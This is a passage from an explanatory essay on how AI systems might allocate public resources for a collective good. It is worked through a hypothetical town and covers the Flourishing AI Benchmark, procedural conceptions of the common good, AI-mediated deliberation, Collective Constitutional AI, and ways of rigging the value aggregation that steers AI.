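In practice the two papers are compatible. A town could let residents choose the system's goals, as Laukkonen and colleagues want, and forbid the system to lie in pursuing them.

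### Whose list of goods?

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores chatbots on seven dimensions of a person's life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The company Gloo directed the research. Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026) describes Gloo as building data and AI tools for faith-based and mission-driven organisations.

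The first six dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who also designed the questionnaire on community well-being. He chose five because almost everyone wants them for their own sake, and added finances because money helps people keep the others. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research by the Barna Group that people active in a church tend to flourish more. They acknowledge that VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not one of its main components.

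The Barna research fits VanderWeele's view better than theirs. If going to church makes people happier and healthier, the happiness and health scores already include the benefit. Many believers would say communion with God is itself the most important part of a good life. That is a better reason for a separate dimension, but it depends on a faith that many people do not share.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than two thirds have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing exams. The others ask for advice, and language models acting as experts judge the replies. Each of the seven dimensions gets one score for correct answers, one for advice on its own topic, and one for how well advice on other topics served that dimension. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

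The OpenAI model o3 scored 74, 43 and 25 for faith, which have a geometric mean of about 43. Its overall score of 72 was the highest of the 28 models in the first round. Without the faith dimension it would have scored about 78, so the choice of dimensions affects the overall score considerably.

The benchmark measures only how judges rate a model's answers and does not track users, so a high score does not show that the model helps anyone flourish. The scores can also be erratic. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions fell from 83 to 37 percent in about six months, although the test settings had not changed.

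The scoring of deference raises a greater concern about paternalism. If the judges consider a reply useless because it defers or does not answer, they give it the minimum score, the same as a harmful reply. This discourages evasion, but it may also penalise a model for telling someone that a decision about their marriage or religion is theirs to make.

Gloo also runs a version based on an explicitly Christian view of flourishing. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *The Flourishing AI Benchmark* by arguing that chatbots are already shaping people's moral and spiritual lives. All 36 models in the June 2026 round scored lower on the Christian version than on the general one. GPT-5 Mini lost 4 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 19. The average faith score fell by 30 points to 50, and the average health score fell by 6 points. Gloo reports that no model scored above 78 on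 the Christian version.

Gloo concludes that the models lean towards secular answers. That is plausible, since leaving God out of an answer about the meaning of life does, in a sense, take a side. But the drop in scores is weak evidence of a secular lean, because a model that tried to serve people of every religion would presumably also lose points on a Muslim or humanist version of the test.

The Christian version at least makes clear whose idea of a good life it uses. A church that picks a chatbot by its score is choosing guidance for people who have joined the church, which is close to what Laukkonen and colleagues mean by consent. A council could not use the score in the same way, because its residents include people of every religion and none.

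Even the general list could cause trouble if a council used it to decide which residents needed help. A contented atheist with 9 out of 10 on six dimensions and 1 on faith would have a geometric mean of about 6.6, while a neighbour with 7 on everything would have 7. The allocator would therefore treat the atheist as needier, and the quickest way to raise her score would be to make her religious. The council could let residents strike out any dimension they did not care about, which would raise her score to 9. But a lonely man who had given up on making friends might then strike out relationships, and the system would stop counting his loneliness as a reason to help him.

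## Who should decide what the collective good is, and must people take part?

A lonely man who removes relationships from his own list mostly affects himself, but the weights on cash, the hall and the river affect all 20,000 residents, including those who would have chosen different weights. The town therefore has to choose one set of weights for everybody.

### Lists and procedures

*AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) distinguishes two ways of defining the common good. A substantive conception specifies the goods in advance, so experts could write down the town's weights without asking anyone. A procedural conception defines the common good as whatever people settle on through a fair shared process.

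Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports on a new list of ten values that Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and others helped to draw up after the King's summit. Whatever the merits of these values, a resident could fairly ask why companies that sell AI helped choose them.

The British foundation Carnegie UK (2026) defines "collective wellbeing" as everyone having what they need to live well now and in the future. It divides this into four parts: the services people need to thrive, a decent minimum living standard, life within the planet's natural resources, and a voice in decisions that affect them. In *Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing* (2026), the foundation urges governments across the UK to make this framework their main approach to governing AI, especially in public services.

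"Collective" here mostly means "for everyone", so a town could achieve all four parts even after its minority language had died out. The last part is unusual for such a list because it counts participation as a good. An allocator that chose a perfect budget without consulting anyone would still leave residents without a voice.

Carnegie UK wants governments to give social, economic, environmental and democratic outcomes equal consideration. Equal consideration doesn't determine how many euros to move from the hall to the river, so a council that adopts the list still needs a procedure for deciding.

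A fair procedure may not produce a definite answer either, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. Suppose the council has some money left over, and three equally large groups of residents rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cash | Hall | River |
| B | Hall | River | Cash |
| C | River | Cash | Hall |

Two thirds of residents prefer cash to the hall, two thirds prefer the hall to the river, and two thirds prefer the river to cash. If the council holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

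Some democratic theorists combine the two conceptions. They hold that an independent standard determines whether a law serves common interests, and that a democratic vote is the most reliable way to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an epistemic conception of democracy. Another of Condorcet's results supports it. If people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time in a group of three and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

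This works only if everyone answers the same question. If residents vote for whatever benefits them personally, a vote on the hall shows only that the group of 19,200 is larger than the group of 800. Jeremy Waldron observes that people often vote on what they think is good for society, so the speakers' position may not be hopeless.

Procedures for deciding the collective good also have to assume some values from the start. Berendt mentions Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, that a society which tolerates everything may let the intolerant destroy it. Some constitutions therefore contain clauses that no majority can abolish. Similarly, the town would have to decide before any vote that the speakers count as equals.

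### Who says what the problem is?

Berendt proposes four questions for projects that use AI for the common good: what the problem is, who defines it, what role knowledge plays, and what side effects may follow. "The drug problem", for example, could mean that people take drugs, that users commit crimes, or that users die. One team focused on deaths and learned from its data how often addicts died of overdoses soon after leaving prison. It gave out emergency overdose kits, and deaths fell. The team would not have arrived at the kits by using a system designed to predict drug arrests.

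The town's "language problem" could be that old speakers have nobody to talk to, that parents can't find lessons, or that the council sends letters only in the majority language. A hall would help with the first two, but a translator would solve the third for much less money. If officials ask the allocator only to compare a hall with cash, they have already answered Berendt's first two questions.

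Gathering more knowledge can do harm. To track the language, the council might record who speaks it at home, and a hostile government could later use those records against the speakers. Berendt recommends gathering only what the task requires. Allocation can also have side effects. Police software that sends patrols to places with many past arrests produces more arrests there, which seem to confirm its predictions. Similarly, an allocator that funded language classes only where enrolment had been high would have no evidence of demand in neighbourhoods without classes.

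Berendt looked for these questions in 99 contributions to recent conferences on AI or data science for good. The vast majority had one social goal and one computational goal. Most took their definition of the problem from a partner organisation, which usually also supplied the data. Only one described an explicit process for involving several groups in defining the problem. The survey dates from 2018, and many of the contributions were slides or short abstracts, which may leave out such discussions.

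### Would anything be missing if a machine supplied everything?

Suppose the town solves all these problems. Its allocator funds the right things every year, and the residents never think about public affairs again.

This resembles what philosophers call a private society, whose members care only about their own lives, families and friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical one that works well. High salaries attract competent judges and legislators, and mutual surveillance keeps them honest. Philosophers in the common good tradition think such a society is still morally defective because nobody in it cares about the courts or the people they serve.

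Part of their case is the practical point that incentives sometimes give officials no reason to do what is right. When President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate, Richardson resigned instead, which hurt his career. An AI allocator has no career to protect, so it might be more dependable than a self-interested official. But whoever controls the system can change its instructions, and if no resident cares about the town's affairs, nobody will notice or object. Using an AI therefore makes it less important that officials care about the public good, but no less important that residents do.

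The other part of the case is about relationships. Parents who feed their children only to avoid a fine are failing them, even if the children eat well. A robot that did the cooking would not make up for the parents' indifference. If citizens also owe one another concern, a machine cannot supply it for them.

A welfarist will deny that anything is missing if everyone's life goes just as well. Someone could also accept the point about parents but doubt the comparison, since a resident can hardly care about 19,999 people, most of them strangers, as a parent cares about a child. Paying taxes willingly and voting with other people in mind might be enough, but residents who never think about public affairs do not meet even this modest requirement.

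In a related argument, Michael Walzer objects to leaving a country's defence to a market in protection, because the rich would buy safety and leave the danger to others. If machines took over the dangerous work, nobody would have to face that danger, and this complaint about unfair burdens would largely disappear.

### Delegating to officials and to machines

Residents already delegate most public business. Few of them know who tests the water, for example, and nobody thinks this makes the town a private society. Delegating the allocation of resources to an AI system might be no different from delegating it to another official.

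Hegel accepted that people in a market follow prices and their own interests, as long as they also belong to a political community that debates common interests and makes laws for the market. Marx thought this was not enough, because ordinary citizens would still never reason together about what they produce and why. A Hegelian could accept an AI allocator if public debate set its aims. A Marxist might welcome its planning but would object if residents could not question its decisions, just as they cannot question a price.

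Human officials also differ from the allocator because they can explain a decision, refuse an order, as Richardson did, and lose their jobs. Berendt argues that people can completely delegate an engineering problem because its goal is well defined, but that social problems require at least some participation because people keep renegotiating the goal. On this view, people could delegate the scheduling of the river works but would need to take some part in deciding how much the river matters.

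Delegation to an allocator can keep residents involved under roughly these conditions:

- residents, or representatives they can vote out, set the aims and can change them
- the council publishes the rule and the reasons for it in terms that residents can dispute
- a named official answers for each decision and can overturn it
- enough people still know how to draw up a budget without the system

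Many town halls that use no AI fail the second condition. The last condition is the easiest to lose, because staff who only approve a system's proposals gradually become unable to make their own.

### Machines that help groups agree

AI can also help people decide what the aim should be. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), participants first write down their opinions on an issue. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

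The experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the revised statements took dissenting views into account rather than appealing only to the majority. The result is useful, but the preference is only modestly above an even split.

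People can endorse a statement without agreeing about much. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" means claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. Everyone in the town might accept that it "should support its heritage within its means" but disagree about whether that includes a hall for 200,000 euros. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also notes that the machine looks for common ground among participants who are already informed, so somebody else would have to tell them what the hall costs and how many people would use it.

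*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that a system which optimises for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Volpe says Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of good discussion, not its goal. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and method of combining opinions already contains a view of what deliberation is for. Both criticisms are fair, but they also apply to human mediators, since a mediator who wants to finish early also steers people towards agreement.

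Many people may not want to take part. In a study of 1,850 people in Germany, respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, and sceptics of AI were especially reluctant. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* points out that the respondents never saw what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. Until it does, a council that used AI mediation could hear mainly from people who like AI.

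In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on general principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The researchers turned the statements with broad support across the groups into a constitution and trained a model to follow it. About half of the constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's version, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

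Participants in both projects could explain themselves in words, unlike the players whose votes trained Koster and colleagues' Democratic AI. But the researchers still chose whom to invite, which statements to merge or remove, and how much support was enough.

### How to rig a collective choice

People can use these choices to steer the outcome. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, divides them into standing (who counts), measurement (how the system finds out what they value) and aggregation (how it combines the answers). People can manipulate standing and measurement when they design the process or when it runs, but Baum treats changes to aggregation as part of the design.

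| | In the design | While it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only people who have lived in the town for ten years | Tell the speakers the wrong date for the vote |
| Measurement | Ask whether the council should "waste" 10 euros per resident on a hall | Spread a rumour that the hall would close the swimming pool |
| Aggregation | Draw voting districts that split up the speakers | |

The way residents' answers are combined can decide the outcome even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose each resident names the value in euros that the allocator should put on the language, beyond its benefits to individuals. The hall wins if the combined figure exceeds 40,000. Of the 20,000 residents, 12,000 say 0, 7,200 say 50,000, and the 800 speakers say 500,000. The mean is 38,000, so the hall narrowly loses.

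If the speakers exaggerate and say 600,000, the mean rises to 42,000 and the hall wins. The council could prevent this by using the median, which is 0 whatever the speakers say. But the median also ignores how much the language matters to them. Baum cites a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showing that, under common conditions, no voting system can remove the incentive to vote tactically. The median removes it here only because the answers lie on a single scale, and only if people prefer results closer to their own figure.

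Baum's most disturbing examples concern who is alive to be counted. If an AI system follows the values of everyone living, a group could change the system's values by killing its opponents. Past violence has a similar effect. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, and genocide has left fewer of them alive to be counted. Suppose an earlier government banned the minority language from the town's schools. A vote between the 800 speakers and the 19,200 other residents would then partly reflect how much the ban reduced the number of speakers.

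Some attempts to influence the result are acceptable. Baum counts the campaign for women's suffrage and the teaching of ethics as good manipulations, using the word very broadly. But a vote can't settle which kinds of influence are acceptable, because the result would depend on who had already influenced the voters. A pure proceduralist therefore needs a standard from outside the procedure. Baum suggests a hybrid in which a system mainly maximises total welfare but follows people's collective choices wherever this reduces welfare only slightly. The hall might fit, if a loss of 2 euros per resident counts as slight.

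Baum also warns that a company could use a rigged process to make its own values look democratic, as authoritarian governments do with sham elections. Residents could test for this by asking whether any result would have made the council change its plan.

### One planner or many?

Berendt links the distrust of substantive lists to the authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century, which all claimed to serve some common good. A ruler who claims to know the good of the whole can dismiss opponents as selfish. An allocator would give such a ruler detailed records on every resident and a formula that made favouritism look impartial.

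Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, draws on the same history but doesn't give up on utopias. He argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and that people must decide how they want artificial general intelligence to transform society. His "pragmatic utopianism" combines humility with hope and looks at how AI could help create the conditions for flourishing. As with the capability approach, providing conditions leaves people freer than prescribing a way of life would. But the town still has to choose which conditions to pay for, and even a humble planner may make that choice alone.

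In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares a world run by a single extremely powerful AI, built by trustworthy people, with a plural world where almost everyone has access to powerful AI systems that keep one another in check. He expects accidents and malicious uses in the plural world but prefers it because plural societies have done the most for freedom and well-being. That record will be less reassuring to someone who thinks a single misuse of AI could be catastrophic.

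Having many centres of decision is easier to defend for budgets. If ten towns each design their own measure of a language's health, a bad measure harms only one town, and the others can learn from it. This advantage disappears if all ten buy the same software, because they will make the same mistake.

Separate centres also let people leave. Residents can move to a better-run town, and the speakers' association can withdraw from the council's scheme and raise its own money. But leaving is hardest for poor people, and people who move away can't take a shared river with them. Leaving also affects those who stay. If the hall is worth n/4 euros to each of n speakers, as assumed earlier, losing 200 of the 800 speakers would cut its total benefit from 160,000 euros to 90,000.

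People who cannot leave need a right of appeal. A resident could show an independent panel that the system wrongly recorded her flat as heated. The 40 speakers whom the association barred could appeal to the council. This is a reason to keep some power above the association as well as below the state. A panel is less suited to hearing a complaint that the language should count for more, because changing the weights takes a political decision.

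### Setting and revising the town's weights

The residents don't have to agree on exact weights, only on whether the language is worth more than the 40,000 euros by which the hall trails cash, and the voles more than the 60,000 that a wall would save. Two residents who value the language at 45,000 and 400,000 disagree enormously but want the same budget. The council could therefore ask people to choose between budgets, and show how much of the million euros would be left for each resident in cash:

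| | Build the wall | Restore the river |
|---|---|---|
| No hall | 38 euros | 35 euros |
| Hall | 28 euros | 25 euros |

Residents should also be able to add options, such as using a school in the evenings, or the council will have defined the problem for them.

Different people have a claim to make different decisions. Baum mentions two principles for standing, or who gets a say: one includes everyone subject to a decision, and the other everyone it affects. All residents give up cash for the hall, so all of them should have a say in its budget, but the speakers can decide how to run it. The towns downstream are not subject to the council, but its plans for the river affect them, which is a reason to consult them about the river but not the hall.

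A simple majority vote could leave the speakers with nothing every year. The council could instead let each resident direct their own 50 euros. The 800 speakers would raise 40,000 euros, a fifth of what the hall costs, and would need 3,200 other residents to give their full share. This would test whether the rest of the town cares about the language, and the majority couldn't veto the hall. The same method would work badly for flood protection, which residents would get whether or not they paid.

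The weights should expire, perhaps every four years, so that keeping them requires a decision. The council should record why it changes them. If a new study finds that the hall improves the speakers' health more than expected, the forecast of benefits to individuals should change, but not the weight on the language. If residents have come to care more about the language for its own sake, the weight should change.

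The allocator should not update the weights on its own based on what people do. If it closed the hall, fewer people would speak the language, and the allocator might conclude that residents cared less about the language and cut its weight again. A vote has a milder version of the same problem, because residents who grow up without the language may not miss it.

Some decisions also deserve more caution because no later vote can reverse them. The council can reverse a cut in cash payments the following year, but it cannot bring back the voles once they are extinct. It could require two votes, a few years apart, before adopting any plan that would probably wipe out a species or end the teaching of the language. However, residents who want the wall would then have to wait years for flood protection.
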